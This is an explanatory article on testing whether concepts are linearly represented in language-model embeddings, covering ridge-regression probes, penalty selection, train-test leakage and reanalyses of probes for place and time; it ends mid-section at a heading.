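# Linear probes and the causal inner product: how to test whether a concept is linearly represented in a model's embeddings

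## What does it mean for a concept to be linearly represented?

A language model turns every text it receives into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that familiar concepts, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman, or whether it is in English or French, correspond to directions in the space of those lists. If this is right, a researcher can read a concept out of a model with a weighted sum and change it with an addition. The idea comes from work on word vectors in the early 2010s, and researchers now use it to build tools for inspecting and steering AI systems. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Those papers use it in different senses, some of which are hard to test.

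### Vectors, layers and scores

A vector is a list of numbers. A vector of two numbers, such as (2, 0.5), can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow that goes 2 units right and 0.5 units up. Its direction is where the arrow points, regardless of length, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have the same direction and (−1, −2) has the opposite one. The dot product of two vectors multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, so (2, 0.5) · (3, 1) = 2×3 + 0.5×1 = 6.5. It is positive when the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees, zero when the angle is 90 degrees, and negative when it is larger. The dot product is therefore a natural measure of how much of a given direction a vector contains.

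Now take the text "Long live the", which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used to test LLaMA-2, a language model from the company Meta. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer adds something to what the previous one left, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express with a formula that simplifies to

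$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ computes from } h_{\ell-1}).$$

Any vector that the model computes for an input is an embedding. The embedding of the last token, "the", after the final layer is the context vector, λ(x) for a text x, and the model reads its prediction of the next token off this vector alone. To do so it stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in LLaMA-2. The dot product of λ(x) and γ(y) is the token's score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

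$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

Real vectors have thousands of numbers. Here is an invented model with two numbers per vector and a vocabulary of four words, in which the context vector of "Long live the" is (2, 0.5):

| Word | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (3, 1) | 6.5 | 72% |
| queen | (2, 3) | 5.5 | 27% |
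| man | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.8% |
| woman | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.3% |

### Three things that "linear" has meant

In the oldest sense, a concept is linearly represented if all its counterfactual pairs, meaning pairs of words or texts that differ only in the concept, differ by a common vector. For the male/female concept, subtracting "king" from "queen" in the table gives (−1, 2), and so does subtracting "man" from "woman". This makes it possible to do arithmetic with words: king − man + woman = (3, 1) − (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 3), which is "queen". Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) made this example famous in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They also trained a network on 320 million words of broadcast news and tested its vectors on 8,000 grammatical questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" The best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, where guessing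 would succeed in a small fraction of a percent of cases. This is strong evidence of some regularity, even though most answers were wrong.

In real models the differences never match exactly, so we have to decide how closely they must agree. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish a strict version, which requires the differences to be equal, from a looser one, which only requires them to lie along the same line. Park and colleagues tested the looser one. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the differences of all pairs but one, checked how well the remaining pair's difference lined up with that average, and compared the result with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs lined up clearly better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

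In a second sense, which doesn't involve pairs, male/female is linearly represented if some linear probe can tell the two apart from embeddings. A linear probe is a small model that computes w · h + b, where h is the embedding, w is a weight vector and b is a number. It predicts "female" if the result is above zero and "male" otherwise. A researcher fits w and b to labelled examples while the language model stays fixed. The probe must then be correct on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to fit it or choose its settings.

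Neither of the first two meanings implies the other, as two small examples show. Suppose "actor" is at (0, 0), "actress" at (2, 3), "waiter" at (0, 3) and "waitress" at (2, 0). A probe that uses only the first coordinate, with a threshold of 1, classifies all four words correctly, yet the male-to-female differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3), which point more than 90 degrees apart. Suppose instead that the embeddings are one-dimensional, with the male words at 0 and 3 and their female partners at 2 and 5. Both differences are 2, but no single threshold separates the male words from the female ones.

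The third meaning is about control, and under it male/female is linear if adding a fixed vector to an embedding changes the gender of what the model writes and nothing else. Adding such a vector is called steering. In the invented model, adding 0.4 × (−1, 2) to the context vector (2, 0.5) gives (1.6, 1.3). This raises the score of "queen" to 7.1 and lowers that of "king" to 6.1, and their probabilities swap.

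Park and colleagues added a male-to-female vector to LLaMA-2's embedding of the text "Long live the". Before the addition, the most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the vector made it "Queen", and adding twice as much made it "queen", with "king" in fifth place. At three times the original amount, "king" dropped out of the top five, and "lady", "woman" and "women" entered it. Over a set of similar texts, the vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king", as it should if it represents gender and not capitalisation.

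In a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch said that these three meanings "a priori do not obviously have anything to do with each other". He and his co-authors proved that they coincide at the final layer under certain assumptions, given a suitable way of measuring angles. At other layers, showing that a concept is linearly represented in one sense does not show that it is in the others.

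### All features, or some

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, popularized the phrase "linearly represented". It calls a representation linear if "features" correspond to directions. A feature is, loosely, any property of the input that one might hope to find inside the model. Chris Olah, a co-author, later wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had combined two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features add and scale like vectors. He thought the second mattered more.

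The hypothesis is also ambiguous about whether all the features a network uses are directions or only some of them, as Smith (2024) pointed out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. One clear exception would refute the strong claim, that all of them are, and researchers have reported several, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a "useful approximation that holds in some settings". Smith considered the weak claim, that some of them are, well supported, but later conceded in a comment on the post that the evidence he had in mind showed little more than that at least one feature is a direction.

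As that concession shows, one good example is enough to establish the weak claim, and no later experiment can refute it. If someone shows that a network stores a word's position non-linearly, a defender can always reply, as Lee and colleagues put it, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" The weak claim therefore gives no reason to expect that the next concept will be linearly represented. Even though it is true, it can't justify using a linear probe for deception, for example. Nor does a result about one model's embeddings guarantee the same result for its successor. Even the strong claim can be protected from exceptions by loosening the meaning of "feature" until they no longer count.

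### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should concern one feature and name the model, the place in the model and the kind of data, rather than treating "the" hypothesis as true or false. Their survey has examples of how much each of these matters. Researchers studying OthelloGPT, a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, fitted probes to tell black discs from white ones and got 62–75% right. Accuracy rose to 99% when they redefined the feature and fitted probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's on the same boards. The theory that ties the three meanings together covers the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure near the middle. In one 28-layer model, both probes and steering worked best at layer 15.

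The choice of data matters at least as much. GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In a more telling case, Sonthalia and colleagues searched 46 vision models for a direction that leads from "two" to "three" in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within a single kind of picture, they found a direction that beat chance in every model. When they tested a direction from one kind of picture on another, it beat chance in only 46.9% of cases. A model can therefore represent "three" linearly in pictures of fingers and in pictures of digits without having one direction that works for both.

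The definition itself has two parts. Fix a model M, a location l in it, and a distribution D of inputs. Specify the feature by a function y_f that gives the correct label for each input, a loss ℓ_f that puts a number on how wrong an answer is, and a tolerance ε. Then the feature has a linear representation at l, for inputs from D, if and only if

$$\exists\, W, b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon .$$

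The first part requires that a weight matrix W and an offset b turn the embedding into an answer whose average error, over inputs of the stated kind, is at most ε. Lee and colleagues call this the *formation* of a representation because it concerns how the input becomes the embedding. The second part concerns the *use* of the representation, or how the embedding affects the output. It requires a specified intervention I_f, a rule for altering the embedding. The model uses the representation if replacing the embedding with its altered version produces the corresponding change in the output.

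"Long live the" does not reveal anyone's gender, so the running example needs a sentence in front of it before there is anything to label:

| Ingredient | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Model M | LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters |
| Location l | the embedding of the last "the", after layer 16 |
| Distribution D | texts like "She is the monarch of England. Long live the", half about women and half about men |
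| Label y_f | 1 for a woman, 0 for a man |
| Loss ℓ_f | 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one |
| Tolerance ε | 0.05 |
| Intervention I_f | add a multiple of the male-to-female direction |

With this loss, the average error is 1 minus the accuracy, so the formation claim is that some linear probe at layer 16 gets at least 95% of such texts right. If no probe does, the claim is false, and no one can defend it by saying that gender was not one of the features in question. The same claim is certainly false before the first layer, where the vector for "the" is the same whether the text began with "She" or "He", so no probe can do better than chance. The tolerance also needs to be chosen carefully, since at ε = 0.5 a probe that always answers "female" would make the claim trivially true.

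The definition leaves some gaps. A failed probe shows only that this particular W and b fell short, although with plenty of data and a sound fitting method, that is usually enough to conclude that no other W and b would work. The formation part makes the second of the three meanings precise, so the actor and waiter example passes it without any common vector. ε applies only to formation. Lee and colleagues set no threshold for use, so a researcher has to decide how far "queen" must rise and in what share of the texts.

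Still, the division into two parts is probably the most useful thing in the proposal, because one can hold without the other. A concept is usually called *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the embeddings of held-out data, and its representation is called *used* if changing it changes the output in the way expected for that concept. For example, every context vector in the invented model could have a third number, +1 for texts about women and −1 for texts about men, while every unembedding vector had a 0 in that position. A probe could then predict gender perfectly, but changing that number would not alter any score.

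Something like this may happen in real models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked in models' embeddings for the category a model assigns to a thing, such as "cetacean" for a dolphin. In Qwen3 14B, their method recovered the right category of living things 80% of the time. When they subtracted the vector for the right category and added one for another, the model came to favour the new category in only 12% of cases. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. Qwen's low figure does not prove that the model ignores the information, since it may rely on a direction that the method missed. But the intervention's low success rate could not have been predicted from the recovery rate alone.

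*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) reports a similar result for gender. Van Koevering and Field had chat models write emails and job applications, and varied the name the user signed the request with. The embeddings contained the gender of the name, but it had no consistent effect on the replies. However, they mainly measured the length, complexity and style of the text. A model that writes equally formal letters for Anna and Peter might still need the gender of the name to choose between "she" and "he", so a claim about whether a model uses a concept must also specify the output.

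## How does a ridge-regression probe work, and how is its penalty chosen?

To test whether a concept is decodable, a researcher fits a weight vector w and an offset b to labelled examples, then estimates how well they predict the labels of other examples of the same kind. Each embedding in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 has 4,096 numbers, and researchers often have fewer labelled examples than that. A linear probe can then fit the examples perfectly even if the labels have nothing to do with the model.

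### Separating arbitrary labels

Three points that are not all on one line can be labelled "female" or "male" in eight ways, and a straight line can separate the two classes in every case. A perfect score on these points is therefore guaranteed, whatever the labels are. With four points, no three of them on a line, a perfect score is no longer guaranteed, because a line can separate only 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which adjacent corners always have different labels.

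Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out what this means for learning machines. Take N points in d dimensions and assume that they are in general position, meaning that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. The number of labellings that a linear probe can separate is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

where the bracket stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1. For four points in the plane this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If there are no more than d + 1 points, the sum runs over every possible k and comes to 2^(N−1), so C(N, d) = 2^N and the probe can separate every labelling.

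Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The proof adds one point to N points that a boundary already separates. If some separating boundary can pass through the new point, shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings extend to two. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying it repeatedly gives the sum.

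In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, a probe can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 texts. At 8,194 texts, it can still separate half of all labellings. Cover also counted how often the label of a new point is undetermined by the training examples, meaning that some separating boundaries put the point on one side and others put it on the other. This happens for C(N, d−1) of the separable labellings, which is 8 of 14 for four points in the plane and about 98% for 8,194 texts in 4,096 dimensions. Cover's count assumes arbitrary labels, and he noted that it leaves out the tendency of real categories to bunch together. A probe is supposed to detect that bunching, but a perfect training score is no evidence of it.

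The same problem arises with numerical labels, such as years. Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that when there are more dimensions than examples, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce any list of numbers exactly. So a researcher needs a rule for choosing one vector, and fresh examples to test it on.

### The ridge solution

Ridge regression chooses by penalizing long weight vectors. Stack the n training embeddings as the rows of a matrix X and put their labels in a list y, for example +1 for texts about women and −1 for texts about men. Subtract the average embedding from every row and the average label from every label. This takes care of the offset b, which the penalty should not affect. The ridge probe is then the w that minimizes

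$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors and the second is the squared length of w times the ridge penalty λ, a positive number that has nothing to do with the context vector λ(x). At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero:

$$-2X^\top(y - Xw) + 2\lambda w = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

If λ were zero and there were more dimensions than examples, XᵀX would have no inverse, and many weight vectors would fit equally well. Adding a positive λ to each diagonal entry makes the matrix invertible, so there is exactly one solution.

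For LLaMA-2 the matrix to invert has 4,096 rows and columns, however few the examples. A rearrangement avoids this. The condition above implies that w = Xᵀα, with α = (y − Xw)/λ. Substituting Xᵀα for w in the definition of α gives λα = y − XXᵀα, and therefore

$$w = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} y .$$

This dual form gives the same w but inverts a matrix with one row per example, so 500 examples give a 500-by-500 matrix. The formula also shows that w is a weighted sum of the centred training embeddings, so a ridge probe gives no weight to a direction along which those embeddings do not vary, even if that direction carries the concept in other texts.

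### What the penalty does to each direction

Any set of embeddings has principal components, which are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a singular value s. The square of s is the sum of the squared positions of the centred embeddings along that direction, so a large s means high variance. Multiplying XᵀX by a principal component just rescales it by s². Ordinary least squares, the case λ = 0, therefore divides by s² along that direction when it inverts the matrix, while ridge divides by s² + λ. The penalty thus multiplies the least-squares weight along each principal component by the shrinkage factor

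$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}.$$

For example, four embeddings might be (5, 0.5), (5, −0.5), (−5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5). Their squares sum to 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, so the singular values are 10 and 1. The sum of the shrinkage factors is the probe's effective degrees of freedom, which measures how many directions the probe can effectively use.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
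| Factor for the direction with s = 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Factor for the direction with s = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 2 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

Suppose the second coordinate encodes gender, with women at 0.5 and men at −0.5. Least squares finds w = (0, 2) and predicts the labels +1 and −1 exactly. With λ = 10, w is (0, 0.18) and the predictions are +0.09 and −0.09. The probe still classifies everyone correctly because the signs are right, but its predictions are far from +1 and −1. If the first coordinate encoded gender instead, the same penalty would give predictions of +0.91 and −0.91.

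The penalty can also change the probe's direction. Suppose the four embeddings have labels 2, 0, 0 and −2, so that both coordinates contribute equally to the label. Least squares gives w = (0.2, 2), which is at 84 degrees to the first axis. Ridge with λ = 10 gives (0.18, 0.18), at 45 degrees. As λ grows, the angle falls towards 6 degrees, the direction of Xᵀy. For a two-class concept, this is the direction of the difference between the class averages.

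So a concept in a low-variance direction is at a disadvantage. With a large penalty, the probe mostly ignores that direction and relies on any high-variance directions that happen to correlate with the labels. With a small penalty, the probe needs more data, because least-squares weights are noisiest where the embeddings vary least. If the labels contain random noise of variance σ², the least-squares weight has variance σ²/s², which is a hundred times larger for s = 1 than for s = 10. Setting λ = 1 cuts the variance at s = 1 to a quarter, but it also shrinks the weight to half its true value on average. This trade-off is often worthwhile. In a simulation with 100 examples and 54 variables, Hastie found the unpenalized weights "wild but unbiased", while a well-chosen penalty brought them much closer to the truth and improved the predictions.

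This disadvantage matters more if models represent concepts in low-variance directions. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, fitted ridge probes to 636 sentences scored from −5 (despair) to +5 (peace and compassion). In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, whose embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, the probe's direction accounted for 4.8% of the total variance, compared with 0.05% for an average direction. But ridge favours high-variance directions, so this is weak evidence about where the concept itself lies.

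### Choosing the penalty

The training data can't be used directly to choose λ, because λ = 0 always fits them best. The usual solution is cross-validation, in which each part of the training data takes a turn as the test:

1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone until the end.
2. Divide the remaining examples into K parts, or folds. According to *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019), statisticians typically use 5 or 10.
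3. List candidate penalties in equal ratios, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and so on up to 100,000.
4. For each fold, compute the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate from the other folds. Use these numbers to standardize all the embeddings, fit a probe on the other folds with each penalty, and measure its error on the fold left out.
5. Take the penalty with the lowest average error, refit the probe on all K folds, and score it once on the test set.

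The candidates form a logarithmic grid because only the size of λ relative to s² matters, and s² can differ between directions by several powers of ten. For the same reason, penalties from different studies are comparable only if the embeddings have the same scale. If every embedding is ten times longer, the penalty must be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a chosen penalty of about 14.7 million, from a grid that went up to 100 million, for centred but not standardized embeddings. A grid that stopped at 1,000 would have missed this value. When the chosen penalty is at the edge of the grid, a better one may lie beyond it, which is a reason to extend the grid.

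Standardizing gives every coordinate the same variance, so a few large coordinates no longer dominate the fit. Coordinates can still be correlated, so variance can still differ between directions, and equalizing it in all directions requires whitening. After standardizing, w is a direction in the standardized coordinates. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation converts w to a concept direction for the original embeddings. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this before using the direction for steering.

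If the means and standard deviations are computed from all the data, information about the test examples leaks into training. The leak is usually tiny for means, but the same mistake is serious for steps that use the labels. For example, if a researcher picks the 50 coordinates that correlate best with the labels in the whole dataset and then splits it, even random labels can produce a high test score when there are thousands of coordinates and few examples. It is safest to repeat every preparatory step for each split, using only the training folds.

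**Leave-one-out.** In the extreme case every fold is a single example. This sounds expensive, since 10,000 examples would need 10,000 fits for each penalty, but ridge has a shortcut. Let ŷᵢ be the probe's prediction for example i after training on everything, and yᵢ* its prediction after training on everything except i. Then

$$y_i - y_i^* = \frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - R_{ii}}, \qquad R = X(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top .$$

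We can derive the formula by adding example i back to the data with yᵢ* as its label. The probe already predicts that label exactly, so the fit stays the same. Ridge predictions are weighted sums of the labels, and Rᵢᵢ is the weight of example i's label in its own prediction. Changing that label from yᵢ* to the true yᵢ therefore moves the prediction by Rᵢᵢ(yᵢ − yᵢ*). This gives ŷᵢ = yᵢ* + Rᵢᵢ(yᵢ − yᵢ*), which rearranges to the formula.

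In the four-point example with gender in the second coordinate and the offset fixed at zero, λ = 1 gives an ordinary error of 0.5 and an Rᵢᵢ of 0.37 for each point. The leave-one-out error is therefore 0.5/0.63 ≈ 0.80, and refitting without the point gives the same number. The leave-one-out error is 0.17 for λ = 0.1 and 1.21 for λ = 10, so leave-one-out would choose λ = 0.1, the smallest of the three penalties. With labels this clean, the chosen penalty barely shrinks the low-variance direction.

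*Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023) notes that computing a ridge fit and all its leave-one-out errors takes time of the same order as the fit alone. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves that, if the examples are independent, a penalty chosen by leave-one-out error predicts as well as the best possible penalty as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow.

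**Nested folds.** The cross-validation error of the winning penalty slightly underestimates its error on new examples, because the penalty won partly by luck on those folds. A separate test set, as in the steps above, avoids the problem. If there are too few examples to set some aside, a researcher can nest one cross-validation inside another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used this method to predict a model's detection rates for 500 concepts from vectors of 5,376 numbers. It held out each of five outer folds in turn and chose among 25 penalties by three-fold cross-validation on the other four, so no example helped choose the penalty used to predict it. The resulting R² was 0.444.

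Choosing the penalty on the same data used to report the probe's score usually inflates that score only slightly, since neighbouring penalties give nearly the same probe. The inflation grows when the researcher also picks the best of many layers. The researcher can instead fix the penalty in advance. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) describes a study whose researchers fixed the penalty at 100 before evaluating on their main benchmark, and used cross-validation over five penalties only to check how much that choice mattered.

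### Splitting by entity, template or source

All of this assumes that the held-out examples are really new. Suppose we combine 40 first names with 25 sentence templates to make 1,000 texts, label each name "female" or "male" by coin flip, and hold out a random 200 texts. All the texts with the same name share a label, so the dataset has only 40 independent examples of gender, and nearly every name in the test set also appears about 20 times in training. By Cover's result, a probe with 4,096 weights can separate any labelling of 40 points in general position. So if each name shifts the embedding in roughly the same way in every template, the probe can memorize the coin flips and score close to 100% on the held-out texts. If we instead hold out 8 names with all their texts, the score should be near 50%.

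Such leaks are easy to create by accident. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect whether an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic contained an error. Their 1,400 texts came from 500 problems, which came from 12 template functions. Random folds put near-copies of the same problem in both the training and test sets, so they repeated the analysis with all versions of a problem in the same fold, and the probes still worked. They also trained on four types of error and tested on a fifth, which is a stricter test because the wrong answers look different from those in training.

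The same problem can arise when samples are close together in time. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict brain activity, where one moment closely resembles the next. The researchers held out continuous blocks of the recording rather than scattered moments.

What to hold out depends on the claim. Showing that a probe works for new names requires holding out names, and showing that it works for other kinds of text requires holding out whole sources. The inner folds, which are used to choose the penalty, need the same grouping. Leave-one-out on the 1,000 texts would remove one text about Anna and keep 24 others, which would favour a penalty that is too small. *Same Evidence, Different Target* kept all items from one scenario in the same fold when choosing the penalty. A leak only in the inner folds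 is less harmful than one between training and test, because it makes the probe worse but doesn't inflate its score.

### Scores, and ridge against logistic regression

For numerical labels the usual score is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

R² compares the probe's squared errors on held-out data with the squared errors from always guessing the mean, ȳ. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the mean. Suppose three people died in 1800, 1900 and 2000, and the probe predicts 1850, 1900 and 1950. The probe's squared errors add up to 5,000 and the mean's to 20,000, so R² is 1 − 5,000/20,000 = 0.75. If the probe gets the order backwards and predicts 2000, 1900 and 1800, R² is −3. Correlation would miss the errors in the first set of predictions, where it is 1 even though two predictions are off by 50 years.

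R² also depends on how spread out the labels are, so equally precise probes can get very different scores on different datasets. A probe that is typically off by a century can have a high R² if the people in the dataset are spread over three thousand years of history, and a negative R² if they all lived in the same century.

For a binary concept, accuracy is the share of held-out examples on the correct side of the threshold. If 90% of the texts are about men, a probe that always predicts "male" is 90% accurate, so many researchers prefer the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance level is 0.5 regardless of class balance. For example, if two texts about women (the positive class) score 3 and 1 and two about men score 2 and 0, the text about a woman scores higher in three of the four possible pairs,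 so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be 1 even when a badly placed threshold reduces accuracy to 50%.

Ridge can handle binary concepts if the labels are +1 and −1, but squared error doesn't suit them well. For an example labelled +1, a prediction of 3 is on the right side and a prediction of −1 is on the wrong side, yet both have a squared error of 4. Logistic regression replaces the squared error with log(1 + e^(−yŷ)), which is 0.05 for the prediction of 3 and 1.31 for the prediction of −1. It also yields probabilities, but it has no closed-form solution and no exact leave-one-out shortcut. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used ridge on ±1 labels because the predictions are linear in the labels, so refitting the probe to thousands of shuffled versions of the labels takes little compute.

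Logistic regression needs a penalty too. If a boundary separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. Cover's result implies that this is common for probes, and Gao and colleagues found that labelled embeddings are often nearly separable. They added a ridge penalty to logistic regression and, across six language models and six datasets, compared tuning it on validation data with using a preset value. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average across layers, but the gain depended heavily on the concept. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 7.4 points on hate speech (from 67.6% to 75.0%) and 1.3 points on sarcastic headlines. A low score from an untuned probe may therefore be due more to the penalty than to the model.

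### Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for place and time

The best-known use of ridge probes is in Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They tested whether language models, which learn only from text, develop something like a map and a timeline. They collected six datasets of names, ran each name through a Llama-2 model, and saved the embedding of its last token at every layer. Then they fitted ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these embeddings, and chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training set.

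Gurnee and Tegmark kept related entries on the same side of the train-test split to prevent leaks. New York University and LaGuardia Airport each have many buildings in the data, so all locations in one complex stayed together. Songs, books and films came with their creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It", so each creator's works stayed together too. Otherwise a probe could have learned roughly when Stephen King was writing and used that to date his other books.

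The R² values below are for held-out names, at a layer 60% of the way through the model. The last two columns instead give the proximity error for the 70-billion-parameter model. For each name, this is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true position than its own prediction is. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Proximity error | Same, with the whole block held out |
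|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, books and films | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
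| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the ridge probe with a small neural network of 256 hidden units improved scores little on any dataset and sometimes lowered them. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the information is linearly represented, or at least linearly decodable.

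They saw that a probe could get a high R² even if the model had no map. Suppose the model only has separate directions for "is in France", "is in Kenya" and other countries. A probe can then predict latitudes well by giving France's direction a weight of 47, Kenya's a weight of 0 and Norway's a weight of 61. The geography would come from the labels and not from the model. To test this, they left out a whole country, state or century during training, with the results shown in the last column of the table. Errors for places rose a lot but mostly stayed well below chance level, while those for dates barely changed. On a plot, the held-out countries tended to lie in the right direction from their true neighbours but not at the right coordinates.

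Gurnee and Tegmark called this "weak evidence" that the model itself represents position, which seems fair. They acknowledged that a direction for "is in Scandinavia" would let a probe place Norway roughly even if its training data included no Norwegian places. They also held out whole types of entity, such as all natural landmarks. For places in the world, the average error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probes were not simply adding up separate latitude features for cities and for lakes. For songs, books and films, it rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

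### The same data three years later

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on the places and historical figures with the same train–test split. He chose among 29 penalties from 0.01 to 100,000 using a method closely related to leave-one-out cross-validation, and picked the layer without using the test data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, he got an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, nearly the same as the original results.

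The result is thus reproducible, but Barenholtz showed that a high R² doesn't require a detailed map. Always guessing the average position of a place's country gives an R² of 0.96, which is better than the probe. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. For the historical figures, knowing just the century would give an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Within centuries, the probe's correlation was 0.12, and its median error overall was 95 years. Because the figures span nearly 2,800 years, an R² of 0.78 requires little more than placing people in about the right century.

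Some of the score does not require a language model. Ridge probes on averaged word vectors, which are fixed in advance for each word, reached 0.50–0.59 for coordinates. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the results of four influential probing studies, including one about geography, with what the input text alone can predict. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

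Barenholtz also held out whole continents, and the probes did worse than guessing the mean. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both with random splits. This is consistent with the earlier result for countries, because a held-out country usually has neighbours in the training data, whereas holding out the Americas leaves nothing nearby. R² also falls when a probe puts a region at the wrong coordinates, even if the region's parts are correctly arranged. With blocks of history held out, R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19, which is poor but better than guessing the mean.

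In a more direct test of the country explanation, Barenholtz removed from the embeddings everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country. The R² of a new probe fell to 0.01 or less. Yet this probe ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, so the embeddings do contain some finer geographical information. The original probe made little use of it because differences between countries account for about 96% of the variance in the coordinates, and minimizing squared error mainly means fitting those differences.

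## Which vector should count as the concept direction?

A ridge probe's weight vector is one candidate for the direction in which the model represents a concept, but changing the penalty can turn that vector by tens of degrees, and other methods give other vectors. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built two vectors that almost perfectly separate questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") from questions about real ones in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Yet the two vectors were about 83 degrees apart. Their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, was 0.11. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

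Two coordinates are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a text is about a woman (g = 1) or a man (g = −1), and is in French (f = 2) or English (f = −2). The first coordinate of its embedding is x₁ = g + f and the second is x₂ = f:

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| English | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |

If we want to predict gender, language is noise. It affects x₁ so much that the English woman scores lower than the French man. Because x₂ contains the same noise, subtracting it from x₁ leaves exactly the gender, x₁ − x₂ = g. The best predictor therefore has the weights (1, −1), which weight x₂ as heavily as x₁ even though x₂ alone contains no information about gender. Any vector (1, −b) with b between 0.5 and 1.5 also classifies all four texts correctly, and these vectors span about 30 degrees.

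### Mean difference, discriminant and ridge

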